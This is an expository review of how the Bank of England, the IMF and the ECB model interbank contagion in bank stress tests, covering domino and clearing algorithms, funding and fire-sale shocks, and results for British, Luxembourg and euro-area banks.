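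How much of the decline came from capital and how much from exposures is less certain than the decline itself. Until 2013, the data included only exposures above 10% of the lender's capital. If a lender's capital grows, an exposure of unchanged size can fall below that threshold and disappear from the data, which the model would treat as a cut in lending. From 2014 the data had no such threshold, and contagion was still negligible.

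Zero recovery is the harshest possible assumption about loss given default, so it can't explain the low figures for later years. Those figures depend on the probabilities of default, and hence on share prices. Because share prices can be calm shortly before a crisis, the model may make banks look safest when they are about to get into trouble. The model also covers only debts among the seven banks, so the failure of a foreign bank such as Lehman could enter the calculation only as part of the first-round loss.

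Results for other markets are less reassuring. *Entangling credit and funding shocks in interbank markets* (Cimini and Serri, 2016) extended DebtRank to include lost funding and fire sales, and found that the interbank market it studied became only slightly more robust after 2008. Because its measure covers more channels, this result doesn't contradict the British finding, but it suggests that the British improvement would look smaller under a broader definition of contagion.

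Abduraimova and Nahai-Williamson used a wider set of British data, drawn from reports in which about 180 firms each listed their 20 largest exposures for every type of product. The network has a few heavily connected banks at its core and many others that deal mainly with them. In simulations with identical banks, this structure was especially prone to contagion. When the researchers gave the banks realistic balance sheets, the risk fell considerably, because the core banks held more capital relative to their interbank exposures. They saw this as support for requiring extra capital from the most connected banks.

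They also tested whether a supervisor could skip the model and watch simple statistics instead, such as the average number of links per bank. With realistic balance sheets, none of the system-wide statistics reliably predicted losses from a shock to all banks. The number of links did help predict how much damage a particular bank's failure would do. They concluded that authorities need to keep modelling contagion explicitly, which requires detailed data. But their own data came from the second half of 2013, when the authorities had last collected such a complete set, and were more than seven years old when the paper appeared.

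### Loans that banks intend to keep

One objection is that many interbank loans are never sold. If a bank holds a loan until it is due and the borrower survives, the bank is repaid in full and the loss recorded in the markdown never happens. The model in *Dynamic Default Contagion in Heterogeneous Interbank Systems* (2020) follows this logic. In it, interbank claims have no market price, so banks value payments due from a solvent debtor in full until it defaults.

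The reasoning in Bardoscia's slides suggests an answer. When a loan falls due, the model values it in full if the borrower has not defaulted. Before then, the model values it at an average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A loan of 100 with a 20% chance of total loss is therefore valued at 80, a markdown that will turn out too large if the borrower survives and too small if it fails.

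That defence is only partly successful. The model averages with risk-neutral probabilities, those that would explain market prices if investors did not mind risk. Since investors do mind risk, these probabilities usually overstate how often borrowers default, so the model tends to overstate the expected loss for a lender that can wait for repayment.

The objection has less force for bonds and derivatives, which banks often carry at market value. Bardoscia and colleagues point out that Lehman's bonds lost half their value almost overnight. A bank also cannot always wait, because its own creditors may act on losses that it has not yet recorded. Silicon Valley Bank, an American bank that failed in March 2023, had large unrecorded losses on bonds that it intended to hold to maturity. The losses came from higher interest rates rather than a weakened debtor, but leaving them unrecorded did not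 stop depositors from running. *Endogenous distress contagion in a dynamic interbank model* (2022) formalises the related idea that expected future defaults are enough to cause distress today.

An overstatement in the British results would matter mainly for 2008, when the estimated losses were large. The estimates for later years were already negligible.

### In the annual tests

The Bank first used the model in its 2016 test, which covered the same seven banks. Under a deep recession in Britain and abroad, the banks lost £44 billion in the first two years, and their combined CET1 ratio fell from 12.6% to a low of 8.8%. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2016) describes the additional losses from interbank exposures as "negligible". When staff ran the model on data from the financial crisis, the effect was material.

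Bank of England staff gave two reasons for the difference. Banks had reduced their unsecured lending to one another, partly because of new liquidity rules, and collateral backed most of the remaining loans, so their value depended less on the borrower's health. Banks also had more capital, so a given loss raised their probability of default by less.

The test revealed capital shortfalls at three banks. Royal Bank of Scotland revised its capital plan, but Barclays and Standard Chartered did not have to because they were already taking steps to strengthen their capital. The Bank attributed none of these shortfalls to contagion. Its published breakdown of the fall in the combined ratio includes losses on loans, trading losses and the cost of past misconduct, but has no separate line for contagion.

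A contagion loss that was negligible for a system losing £44 billion might still have pushed Barclays down to its minimum pass mark. Barclays' CET1 ratio fell to 6.9%, just above the minimum of 6.8% (though below the higher standard that the Bank set for globally important banks). With risk-weighted assets of £400 billion at that point, the margin was roughly £400 million.

The model did not visibly affect decisions in the following year either. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2017) reports that no bank needed to strengthen its capital as a result of the test. The Financial Policy Committee doubled the countercyclical buffer, an extra layer of capital that it can raise or lower for all banks, from 0.5% to 1%, but it based that decision on the banks' losses on British loans, which are first-round losses.

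In these two tests, the Bank used the contagion estimates to check one source of risk, and they did not change any published capital decision. This is consistent with the 2013 plans, in which staff said they did not expect to link test results mechanically to policy. Bardoscia and colleagues likewise described the model as a way for regulators to monitor solvency contagion. A monitoring tool can be useful even when it finds nothing, if it covers the channels through which trouble is likely to spread.

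In 2016, the Bank called the model a "partial" account of systemic risk. In *Measuring the stability of the banking system*, Covi and Škrinjarić (2025) applied a broader model to British banks for 2015–2024. In this model, banks react to shocks, and their reactions can turn a loss of capital into a shortage of cash or the reverse. In a summary of the work, *Beyond the Sum of Its Parts* (2025), Covi and Škrinjarić attribute about a third of default risk to amplification, including the banks' own reactions. Since direct solvency contagion was already negligible by 2015, most of that third probably comes from channels that the earlier model left out. They also found that restricting dividends during a crisis could significantly reduce systemic risk.

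## The IMF's network simulations in country assessments

The Bank of England's solvency contagion model covers only what British banks owe one another. The IMF needed broader coverage for its FSAP reviews because banks in some countries it examines, such as Luxembourg, deal mainly with foreign banks. Its teams usually start from the method in Espinosa-Vega and Solé's *Cross-Border Financial Surveillance* (2010). This method extends the domino algorithm so that a bank can also lose money when one of its lenders fails, and guarantees can shift a loss from one bank to another.

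### Losses that travel both ways

The method begins with a bank's balance sheet, whose two sides must be equal:

loans to other banks + other assets = capital + deposits + other borrowing + loans from other banks

If another bank defaults, the first item on the left shrinks, and capital must shrink by the same amount. Espinosa-Vega and Solé call this a credit shock. It works as in the domino algorithm, with λ as the loss given default.

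A failed bank also stops lending, which causes a funding shock. Its borrowers have to find the money elsewhere and can replace only part of it. To repay the rest they sell assets at a depressed price, and the loss on the sale comes out of their capital:

funding loss = δ × ρ × amount borrowed from the failed bank

Here ρ is the share of the lost funding that the borrower cannot replace, and δ is the fall in asset prices divided by the new, lower price. Espinosa-Vega and Solé set ρ at 0.35 and δ at 1, so prices halve. A bank that had borrowed 100 from the failed bank replaces 65 and has to raise the other 35 by selling assets. At half price, it has to sell assets with a book value of 70, so it loses 35.

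In the combined run, a bank fails when

λ × (its claims on failed banks) + δ × ρ × (its debts to failed banks) > its capital

With the funding shock included, a loan can pass losses from lender to borrower as well as from borrower to lender. In the four-bank example, with a loss given default of 60%, C's failure causes its creditor D to lose 3. B has no claim on C but has borrowed 6 from it, and loses 2.1 through the funding shock.

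A bank that has insured a loan with a guarantee or credit derivative passes the loss to the insurer, an arrangement Espinosa-Vega and Solé call a risk transfer. They increase each bank's claims on a failed debtor by the guarantees it has sold against that debtor, and reduce them by the guarantees it has bought. If the guarantor fails, the algorithm deletes its guarantees, and the exposure returns to the bank that bought them. The parameter θ is the share of sold guarantees for which the seller has set no money aside. Espinosa-Vega and Solé had no reliable estimate of θ, so they gave it the same value as λ.

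### Eighteen banking systems at the end of 2007

Espinosa-Vega and Solé tested the method on cross-border lending figures for December 2007 from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). They covered 14 European countries, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, and treated each country's whole banking system as one bank. They set the loss given default at 100% because creditors recover nothing in the first days after a default.

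The BIS publishes its figures both by immediate borrower and by ultimate risk. If Deutsche Bank's London subsidiary lends to Santander's London subsidiary, the loan counts as German lending to the United Kingdom by immediate borrower, but as German lending to Spain by ultimate risk, provided that Santander's head office guarantees the debt. The table shows how many other banking systems fail after each default, using both sets of figures.

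| Country whose banks default | Credit shock, immediate borrower | Credit and funding shock, immediate borrower | Credit shock, ultimate risk | Credit and funding shock, ultimate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 17 | 10 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 14 | 9 | 13 |
| Italy | 7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 14 | 0 | 13 |
| Germany | 0 | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| Spain | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

None of the other twelve countries brings down more than one system in any run.

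With only the credit shock and the immediate-borrower data, the banking systems that fail after an American default hold 96% of the capital in the sample, compared with 45% after a British default. Both figures include the capital of the country that defaults first, and American banks hold about a third of the total. Italy's default brings down France first, then Belgium, Germany and Switzerland, and finally Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden.

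When the funding shock is added, a default in France, Germany or Spain causes 14 knock-on failures instead of none, because their banks were large lenders as well as borrowers. Espinosa-Vega and Solé suggest that many earlier studies found little contagion because they looked only at credit losses. That is plausible, but the size of the increase depends on values of ρ and δ that they assumed rather than estimated. The combined run also gives a less useful ranking, because the same 15 systems fail whether the first default is in France, Germany, Italy, Spain or the United Kingdom. Only the United States, Canada and Japan survive.

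The choice of data matters just as much. When exposures are counted by ultimate risk, Italy and Spain bring down no other banking system, and Germany brings down one instead of 14. Only the United States and the United Kingdom remain prominent in every version of the simulation, though France does too in the versions that include funding. Espinosa-Vega and Solé recommended running the simulation on both datasets and comparing the results.

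Risk transfers make the ranking even more uncertain. The BIS figures gave the total guarantees between countries but did not show whose default each guarantee covered. When Espinosa-Vega and Solé spread the guarantees in the same proportions as ordinary loans, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland became more resilient to some shocks. They then assumed that Belgian and Swiss banks had guaranteed only French debts, and Dutch banks only German ones. Under that assumption, France's default brought down 11 other banking systems through credit losses alone, compared with none before. They presented this as an argument for collecting better data, and all their results as illustrations of the method.

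### Scores for harm and vulnerability

Like the OeNB's rankings of banks, the simulations separate the harm a country causes (the number or the capital of the systems that fail after its default) from its vulnerability. Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland were the most vulnerable. Each failed in 4 of the 17 runs that began with another country's default, and in 7 when the funding shock was included.

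Counting failures hides near misses. In the credit-only run Germany's default brings down no other system, but it destroys 96% of the capital of Swedish banks. IMF country teams have therefore used two averages as well:

contagion index of a bank = average loss of the other banks when it fails, as a percentage of each one's capital

vulnerability index of a bank = its own average loss over the separate failures of all the other banks, as a percentage of its capital

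The contagion index gives every affected bank the same weight. A bank whose failure would ruin two tiny lenders can score higher than one whose failure would badly weaken the country's largest bank, so a supervisor also needs to know which banks would be affected.

### How a country team does the work

Network analysis soon became a regular part of the IMF's work. The Executive Board discussed it in October 2010, and *Public Information Notice No. 10/150* (2010) records that directors saw a map of cross-border links as a "valuable first step" towards maps of systemic risk. According to Bricco and Xu's *Interconnectedness and Contagion Analysis* (2019), a practical guide for assessment teams, a 2014 review of the FSAP called for deeper analysis of such links and closer integration with stress tests.

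The work they describe has three phases, and in the first a team maps the financial system. Supervisors usually hold the confidential data on loans between individual banks, while the BIS publishes country totals for cross-border lending. The map helps the team decide which network to simulate. In Spain in 2017, for example, claims within banking groups were larger than claims between them, and the five largest banks accounted for more than 85% of interbank loans. Where claims within groups are much larger, contagion between separate banks may be less of a concern.

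In the second phase, the team simulates failures among banks, between banks and other sectors such as insurance, or across borders. Bricco and Xu recommend starting with the 2010 method when exposure data exist. They also advise adding a method based on market prices, which identifies institutions whose shares or bonds move together. Such methods can detect links that exposure matrices do not contain, such as investors' belief that two banks have the same weaknesses. But they usually cannot identify where contagion starts, and prices may move together because of a common cause.

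Teams also vary the assumptions. In the 2018 assessment of the euro area, which included a simulation of a global network, raising the loss given default from 60% to 80% and the share of funding lost from 50% to 65% more than doubled the number of banks in acute distress in that network. Within the euro area alone, only one bank reached acute distress, even under extreme assumptions.

A team can also build the simulation into the main stress test, as one did for Indonesia in 2017. After each year of the scenario, banks that had fallen below the pass mark defaulted on their debts to other banks. The next year started from the capital the others had left. By the end, contagion had lowered the capital ratio by about half a percentage point. This is the clearest use of the IMF method as a contagion module in the strict sense, since elsewhere the failures were often assumed rather than caused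 by a scenario.

In the last phase, teams turn the results into advice. They typically present a network diagram and bar charts of the two indices, with banks identified by number instead of name. Bricco and Xu warn against basing a recommendation on any single result. Of the 19 recommendations they list from past assessments, eight are for better data or analysis. Others concern cooperation between countries' supervisors or limits on particular exposures.

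### Luxembourg and its foreign parents

The IMF's *Luxembourg* (2017) shows both the strengths of the method and how much its results depend on the choice of network. It first examined 16 banks that together held 73% of the banking sector's assets. No bank's failure would have caused another to fail, because each bank's capital exceeded its total claims on the other 15. The failure of the most contagious bank would have cost the others less than 0.4% of their capital on average. Adding the 12 largest insurers changed these results little.

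However, most of these banks were subsidiaries of foreign groups, and many lent heavily to their parents. The IMF team therefore built a second network of 20 Luxembourg banks, 8 smaller local ones, 26 parent groups and 104 other banks. Staff had to work with the confidential reports in a secure room at the European Central Bank (ECB). The data covered only lending exposures of at least 10% of a bank's capital and each bank's ten largest sources of funding. The hardest part was matching names, since banks reported the same counterparty differently.

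The simulation used a loss given default of 40% and kept the 2010 values for the funding shock. It was then repeated with loss rates from 5% to 100%. At a 5% loss rate, six of the 20 banks lost more than their capital when a parent failed. Seven more did so at rates of up to 40%.

The 5% run is harsher than it sounds, because a subsidiary loses 5 cents on each euro it has lent to the failed parent, but the funding shock costs it 35 cents on each euro it has borrowed from the parent. The team varied only the loss rate on lending. It also used gross exposures, ignoring collateral and other protection, and said that this overstated the banks' vulnerability.

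Luxembourg banks' claims on their own groups averaged almost six times their capital. The normal limit for lending to one group is 25% of capital, but the banks had waivers. According to Bricco and Xu, the assessment recommended supervising these exposures more closely, requiring banks to show that they still qualified for the waivers, and collecting data on more than the ten largest funding sources.

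The simulation supports this advice but was hardly needed to reach it. If a bank has lent its parent six times its own capital, a 17% loss on the loans wipes out the bank's capital, which anyone with the exposure data can calculate by hand. The same is true of Romania's 2018 assessment, which recommended an extra capital buffer against banks' large holdings of government debt. These had grown from under 5% of banks' assets in 2008 to about 22%, and the team could see that concentration in the exposure data without a simulation.

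### Single banks instead of whole countries

Espinosa-Vega and Solé concede that it is probably unrealistic for a country's entire banking system to default on its foreign debts at once. A country total also does not show which banks made the loans or how much capital they hold. Bricco and Xu add that the simulation's parameters may be unrelated to the scenario in the main stress test, and that a bank does not immediately lose its funding when a lender fails unless the loan is due.

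Later IMF work addresses some of these criticisms. For the 2025 assessment of the euro area, staff simulated the failure of 72 banks, one at a time, using supervisory data for June 2024. The banks held about 90% of the euro area's banking assets and had 377 large exposures to one another. *Risk Propagation in the European Banking System* (Valderrama and Varghese, 2026) describes the analysis, which informed the IMF's *Stress Testing the Banking Sector* (2025).

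This version calculates a separate loss given default for each exposure from the collateral and guarantees behind it. A bank fails when it breaches its minimum capital requirement, well before its capital reaches zero. The funding assumption is harsher than in 2010, because when a bank fails, its borrowers lose all the funding it provided. A borrower can first pledge spare liquid assets to the central bank for cash, and it sells other assets at a 50% discount only if that is not enough. A bank also fails if it runs out of assets to sell.

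Valderrama and Varghese simulated the 72 failures under three sets of conditions. In the second, every bank has already lost money because its five largest non-bank financial counterparties, such as investment funds, have defaulted. The third adds market turmoil that lowers the value of liquid assets by 10% and makes half of the protection against credit losses worthless.

| Conditions | Bank failures that bring down others | Knock-on failures in total | Largest loss, % of the other banks' capital |
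|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Non-bank defaults | 3 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Non-bank defaults and market turmoil | 7 | 11 | 4.4 |

The knock-on failures are more informative here than the percentages. The non-bank defaults reduce the average bank's capital by 11% before any bank fails, so the same loss would probably be a larger percentage of the remaining capital. This effect alone is about large enough that it could explain several of the increases between the first two sets of conditions. The failures follow the pattern of the Austrian simulations, in which contagion became likely only after a common shock had weakened many banks.

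All the losses came through the credit channel. The funding shock, which had greatly changed the results in 2010, added nothing this time because banks had enough liquid assets to replace the funding they lost. Valderrama and Varghese link this to the abundant liquidity in the euro area at the time and warn that this liquidity is shrinking. They also had no data on what banks borrow from non-banks, which might withdraw their money quickly in a crisis.

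The European Banking Authority writes common rules for EU banks, including guidelines on which banks count as systemically important. The assessment recommended that if the Authority reviews these guidelines, it should check whether they adequately reflect links with non-banks and consider including those links when calculating the extra capital that systemically important banks must hold. Valderrama and Varghese go further and suggest the contagion index as an additional criterion for identifying these banks. By contrast, the IMF's *Spain* (2024) reports no significant vulnerability of Spanish banks to banking trouble abroad.

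The simulated banks are still largely passive. They respond to lost funding, but they don't cut off a weakening borrower before it fails or raise new capital. Contagion also still spreads through a chain of bank failures, and Valderrama and Varghese leave for future work the losses that a solvent bank's downgrade could impose on others.

Their network also has a narrower geographic scope than the 2010 one. It contains individual banks, but only those in the euro area, so a failure in the United States or Britain cannot start a cascade in it. Extending it to foreign banks and to non-banks would require authorities in different countries and sectors to share confidential data, as Espinosa-Vega and Solé called for in 2010.

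## The European Central Bank's interbank models, 2013 to 2019

Grzegorz Hałaj and Christoffer Kok of the ECB modelled contagion among the EU's largest banks without supervisory reports of who had lent how much to whom, which the IMF could use for its 2025 assessment of the euro area. They knew only how much each bank had lent to and borrowed from other banks in total. They generated 20,000 possible matrices of exposures between banks, instead of estimating one, and studied the whole range of losses. *Assessing interbank contagion using simulated networks* (Hałaj and Kok, 2013) describes the method, which ECB staff then built into their stress-test models.

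By 2019 the ECB had data on real exposures, and its estimate of contagion losses was several times larger than in its earlier simulations. Most of the difference probably comes from a change in what counts as a failed bank, rather than from a danger the simulations had missed.

### Twenty thousand possible networks

The sample consisted of 89 banks, mostly from the euro area, that had taken part in European Banking Authority (EBA) stress tests. The EBA had published a breakdown of each bank's business by country. Hałaj and Kok turned these figures into a "probability map", which gives the chance that a bank in one country lends to a bank in the same country or in another. They treated banks with at least a quarter of their exposures in other EU countries as a separate, international group.

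To generate one network, a computer repeats four steps:

1. Pick two banks at random, one as borrower and one as lender.
2. Keep the link with the probability given by the map. Otherwise, pick another pair.
3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. The lender supplies that fraction of what the borrower still owes, up to the amount the lender still has to place.
4. Subtract the loan from both banks' totals, and go on until all interbank debt has a lender.

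In the four-bank example, maximum entropy shrank B's claim on A from 8 to about 4.4, and the cascade disappeared. Suppose the random procedure picks and keeps this link first. A owes 10 in total, so any random number of 0.8 or more gives B its maximum claim of 8. That happens one time in five, and only the true matrix then meets the remaining totals. The procedure does not identify which of its networks is the true one, but it can generate dangerous networks that an even spread of loans rules out.

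On the real totals, maximum entropy also made the one Hungarian bank in the sample a more important link between other banks than any German bank, which Hałaj and Kok found counterintuitive.

They calculated losses with a modified version of Eisenberg and Noe's clearing method. One bank fails and pays nothing to the others. Any other bank pays its interbank debts in full unless its losses on interbank claims exceed its capital:

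amount a bank fails to pay = its losses on interbank claims − its capital

Under the clearing method, if A pays nothing in the four-bank example, B loses 8, which is 3 more than its capital, so it pays C 3 less than it owes. C loses 2 on A and 3 on B, which uses up exactly its capital of 5, so it still pays D in full. Losses total 13. Under the domino algorithm with a loss given default of 100%, B and C would pay nothing, and losses would total 21. The clearing method therefore produces milder cascades from the same network, especially without the failure costs that RAMSI included.

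For each of the 20,000 networks, Hałaj and Kok calculated the average fall in banks' capital ratios after a single failure. It exceeded 0.2 percentage points in only 1% of the networks and was negligible in nearly all the others. Forced asset sales added little as long as banks sold only enough to cover the cash they had not received. Losses were far larger when banks also sold assets to restore their original ratio of assets to capital, since a bank with assets of 20 times its capital then has to sell about €20 of assets for every €1 it loses. The chart of those losses has a scale up to 12 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the main results. The assumption about how banks react mattered more than the choice among most of the networks.

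EU law at the time normally barred a bank from lending more than 25% of its capital to one borrower. It also capped a bank's total large exposures, meaning those above 10% of its capital, at eight times its capital. In simulated networks that met these limits, the average loss stayed below about 0.05 percentage points. These networks are more realistic, so the main results probably overstate direct contagion.

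Hałaj and Kok also built an index of how likely each bank's failure is to spread, which is much faster to compute than the full simulation. By this index, only about a dozen of the 89 banks were dangerous to the system, mainly German, French and Spanish ones. Most failures hit banks in the same country first, and many never spread abroad. The index had a 64% correlation with average losses in the worst tenth of simulated cases, which is good enough for a first list of banks to watch but not for a precise ranking.

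The 1% figure is a share of simulated networks. It would be the probability of a dangerous network only if the procedure generated each kind of network as often as it occurs in reality. Hałaj and Kok called their probability map an arbitrary choice, forced on them by the lack of data. The procedure also tends to concentrate a borrower's debt among a few lenders, because the first lender it picks supplies half of the debt on average and the second a quarter. It therefore produces too few networks in which a large bank has many loans of similar size. Hałaj and Kok wrote that the simulated networks would ultimately need checking against real ones.

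### The last of four steps

The method became part of STAMP€ (Stress-Test Analytics for Macroprudential Purposes in the euro area). "Macroprudential" means concerned with the financial system as a whole. *STAMP€* (Dees, Henry and Martin, 2017) presents the framework as a set of linked models in four steps. The first step designs the scenario. The second uses separate "satellite" models to translate the scenario into effects such as loan defaults, interest margins and trading losses. The third applies these effects to each bank's balance sheet to calculate its new capital ratio. The fourth models contagion and the effects of weakened banks on the economy.

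ECB staff had used earlier versions of these models since 2009 to support the EU-wide stress tests, in which banks calculate their own results. The top-down figures from the first three steps help the authorities check the banks' numbers. The EU-wide tests themselves leave out second-round losses.

In Hałaj's chapter on interbank contagion, the scenario determines which banks fail first. A bank defaults on its debts to other banks if its capital ratio drops below a threshold, such as a CET1 ratio of 4.5%. The scenario has already reduced the other banks' capital when they face these defaults, which is why a small first-round loss is dangerous in the four-bank example.

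Even so, contagion losses were small in the five scenarios Hałaj ran, which were like those in the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* and again used 20,000 networks. In three scenarios, the losses were close to zero even in the upper part of the range. In the harshest, which combined several shocks, contagion lowered the banking system's CET1 ratio by a further 0.3 percentage points at most, and fire sales added only a few hundredths of a point. The chapter attributes the small losses to well-spread exposures and limited lending to the countries where banks failed. An application to the 2016 EU-wide test gave similar results.

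Dees and colleagues don't present this as proof of safety. They note that direct lending between banks had been declining as a channel of contagion since the crisis, and that the model's fire sales follow a mechanical rule that leaves out herd behaviour.

### Reports of large exposures

The rules that limit large exposures also provided better data, because they require banks to report any exposure above 10% of their eligible capital to their supervisor. The STAMP€ chapter describes an attempt to build a network from the reports for the end of 2015. Some banks had not marked which of their borrowers were banks. Lenders spelled the same borrower's name in different ways, and many left out the identification code that would have shown it was the same borrower. Staff had to match the names before they could calculate anything. Luxembourg's assessors had the same problems.

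*CoMap*, short for "contagion mapping" (Covi, Gorpe and Kok, 2019), presents a contagion model built on these reports. The data for the end of 2017 covered 2,830 banking groups worldwide and exposures of €2.4 trillion, including loans, securities, derivatives and off-balance-sheet commitments. The data also included the collateral and maturity date for each exposure.

CoMap extends the method of Espinosa-Vega and Solé, in which a bank can lose money both as a lender and as a borrower. The 2010 version used the same few parameters for every bank. CoMap uses the reports to set a separate loss given default for each exposure, and a separate funding loss and fire-sale discount for each bank. A bank fails if

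capital − failure threshold < credit losses + fire-sale loss

where

fire-sale loss = discount × (funding withdrawn − spare liquid assets) ÷ (1 − discount)

The fire-sale loss is zero if spare liquid assets cover the withdrawals. A bank also fails if it cannot raise enough cash even by selling everything it can.

A hypothetical bank has capital of 12 and fails if its capital falls below 10. Other banks withdraw 10 of funding, but it has only 6 in spare liquid assets. To raise the other 4, it sells assets worth 5 at a 20% discount and loses 1. It also loses 1.5, half of the 3 it lent to a failed bank. The total loss of 2.5 reduces its capital to 9.5, so it fails. CoMap still models domino contagion, but the threshold for failure can be far above zero.

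Covi and colleagues simulate the failure of banks inside and outside the euro area, one at a time, and rank them by a contagion index and a vulnerability index, as IMF country teams do. Supervisors can update both indices every quarter. By the rule above, the vulnerable banks are those with little capital above the threshold, large unsecured claims on other banks and few liquid assets. A small bank can meet this description, but a bank must owe or lend a lot of money to others to spread losses. The rankings therefore depend on banks' own balance sheets as well as on the network.

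ECB staff also used the new reports to estimate the probability of several banks failing at the same time, whether through contagion or because they were exposed to the same parts of the economy.

### Ninety-one banks in a recession

*Macroprudential stress test of the euro area banking system* (Budnik, Balatti and colleagues, 2019) made CoMap part of a full stress test. The test covered 91 large banks in 19 countries that held about 70% of the euro area's banking assets. It used the EBA's 2018 scenario, in which the euro area's GDP in 2020 is 7.8% lower than in the baseline. The core model was new, but many of its equations came from STAMP€, parts of which the ECB later replaced.

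Banks' balance sheets stay the same size in the EBA's test, but in this one banks can react. Those short of capital lend less, pay smaller dividends and try to charge more for loans. The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell from 14.4% at the end of 2017 to 11.2% in 2020. It fell less than with constant balance sheets because the banks had fewer loans to hold capital against. However, they lost €35 billion more capital. Lending also shrank by 11% instead of growing by 9%, a harm to borrowers that capital ratios don't show.

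Budnik and colleagues then added a credit crunch to the scenario, in which banks' cuts in lending reduced GDP by a further 1.6 percentage points. They ran CoMap on the result. Any bank whose capital had dropped below its full target (minimum requirements, all buffers, and the extra amount that supervisors recommend) defaulted on the unsecured part of its debts to other banks. It also withdrew any funding it had provided for less than 30 days. These defaults could push other banks below their own targets, causing them to default in turn. The calculation started afresh for each quarter, and its losses did not affect the economy.

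The paper gives two sizes for the resulting loss. In the summary, contagion takes a further 0.75 percentage points off the CET1 ratio by the end of 2020, while the main text gives an average of 1.75 points across all quarters and a final ratio of 8.8%. Both figures can be right only if contagion was much larger earlier in the scenario, which would be odd because capital keeps falling. The paper does not explain the difference. On these figures, the loss from contagion was between about a quarter and just over half of the first-round fall of 3.2 points. Smaller banks outside the group of 91 lost 1.3 points on average.

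The paper's main conclusion, that the system was resilient, is based on the original scenario and does not account for contagion. *A bird's-eye view of the resilience of the European banking system* (Budnik, 2019), a summary that the ECB published four months earlier, has no section on interbank contagion.

The paper also compares the model's projections with what banks expected. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches over the whole financial system, had asked 18 of the largest euro area banks how they would respond to the same scenario if they were free to react. Both the banks' answers and the model's projections showed lending to companies falling most, and foreign lending falling more than domestic. But the banks expected to earn about €25 billion in total over the three years, while the model projected a loss of more than €120 billion for the same banks. With constant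 balance sheets, the loss was about €65 billion. The banks also expected to raise new capital in the middle of the crisis.

The banks were probably too optimistic, since none of them could know what the other 17 would do at the same time. The questionnaire also covered only each bank's own reactions, so the comparison cannot show whether the contagion estimate is right.

### Did real data change the result?

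The three exercises differ in more than their data.

| Exercise | Network | Which banks default first | Fall in capital ratio from contagion, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 simulations | 20,000 simulated | One bank at a time, by assumption | Above 0.2 in 1% of networks |
| STAMP€ chapter, 2017 | 20,000 simulated | Those below a low threshold, such as a CET1 ratio of 4.5% | At most about 0.3 |
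| Macroprudential test, 2019 | Reported large exposures | Those below their full capital target, buffers included | 0.75 or 1.75 |

None of the papers ran the same default rule on both simulated and reported networks, which would have been the proper test. But figures in the 2019 paper show how much the rule matters. In the original scenario, before the credit crunch, about half of the 91 banks ended up below their full target. Fewer than 10%, holding 2.8% of the group's assets, had trouble meeting their minimum requirements. With the minimum as the threshold for default, very few banks would have started a cascade.

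The higher threshold also makes each cascade spread further. The invented bank, with capital of 12, may legally lend up to 3 to any one bank. Losing all of one such loan would wipe out its surplus of 2, and it would count as failed. If failure meant running out of capital, it would have to lose four such loans.

The stricter rule is hard to defend as a forecast. Buffers exist so that banks can use them in a crisis, and Budnik and colleagues say that a shortfall against the full target would not necessarily lead regulators to act. Investors may well avoid a bank with such a shortfall, and the paper cites evidence that markets as well as regulators hold banks to their capital targets. But trouble borrowing does not by itself wipe out creditors' unsecured claims, so the 2019 figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

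The IMF's 2025 simulation for the euro area points the same way. It combined reported large exposures with the lower threshold, and under normal conditions it produced no knock-on failures. (It left out banks from outside the euro area, which would tend to lower its result.)

Few studies directly compare the simulated networks with real ones. Dees and colleagues report that the simulated networks had a similar structure to the one the EBA found in data on the EU interbank market at the end of 2011, with well-connected international banks linking clusters of domestic ones. They give no measure of the similarity, and two networks with the same general shape can still differ in a large exposure that matters for contagion. Gabrieli, Salakhova and Vuillemey (2015), in *Cross-border interbank contagion in the European banking sector*, used records of actual loans between banks to generate realistic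 networks.

On this evidence, data on real exposures did not overturn the finding that direct contagion between large European banks is usually small. Their main benefit is that a supervisor with the reports can see which bank has made a dangerous loan and ask it to lend less, whereas a simulated network shows only that some arrangement of loans would be dangerous. Aarab, Gottron and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating granular data into a multilayer network*, write that applied work still often relies on simulated networks, or on a single type of exposure, because the detailed datasets are hard to reconcile.

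## The European Central Bank's 2025 test of banks, funds and insurers

By 2025 the ECB had reconciled enough of its datasets to simulate banks, investment funds and insurers in one network. Its earlier models, STAMP€ and CoMap, dealt mainly with what banks owed one another. The newer model, Interconnected System-wide stress test Analytics (ISA), also covers a bank's losses when others sell the kinds of shares and bonds it owns. *Shock amplification in an interconnected financial system of banks and investment funds* (Sydow, Schilte and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, and *Banks and non-banks stressed* (Sydow, Fukker and colleagues, 2024) added insurers.

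*Integrating contagion risk into the 2025 EU-wide stress test* (Grassi, Kosiahn and colleagues, 2025) used ISA as a contagion module for that year's test. It found that second-round losses would lower banks' CET1 ratios by a further 0.29 percentage points on average.

The network contains 96 banks and about 21,000 open-ended investment funds, whose investors can ask for their money back at short notice. The analysis focuses on the nearly 8,000 fund groups based in the EU. The test combines each country's insurers into one, which is more diversified than a real insurer and so harder to bankrupt. The data cover positions at the end of 2024 and come from supervisory reports, a register of loans, statistics on who holds which securities, and a commercial database on funds.

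A market crash hits the funds first and hardest because bonds and shares whose market prices can fall make up 81% of their assets (€46 trillion), compared with 36% of the insurers' (€3 trillion) and 15% of the banks' (€4 trillion).

### One run of the model

The run starts with the market part of the EBA's adverse scenario, in which euro area share prices fall by 52%. Every institution marks down its securities at once. Banks also take a quarter of the loan losses and other non-market losses that the official test projected for them in its first year. Insurers pass part of their loss on to policyholders, whose contracts often give them a share of the insurer's profits.

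Investors then start to leave the funds. In the 2024 version, the model calculates the outflow as

outflow = sensitivity × fall in the fund's price × shares held by outside investors

By this point many institutions are short of cash, and the model repeats the following steps:

1. Creditors write off what they lose on any institution that failed in the previous round.
2. Institutions with spare cash lend to those that need it.
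3. Institutions that are still short ask funds for their money back and sell securities.
4. The sales push prices down, and everyone who holds the same securities marks them down. Fund shares lose value too, so the insurers, banks and other funds that own them take a loss.
5. The model checks who has failed. A bank fails if its CET1 ratio is below 4.5% or if its liquid assets cannot cover its outflows.

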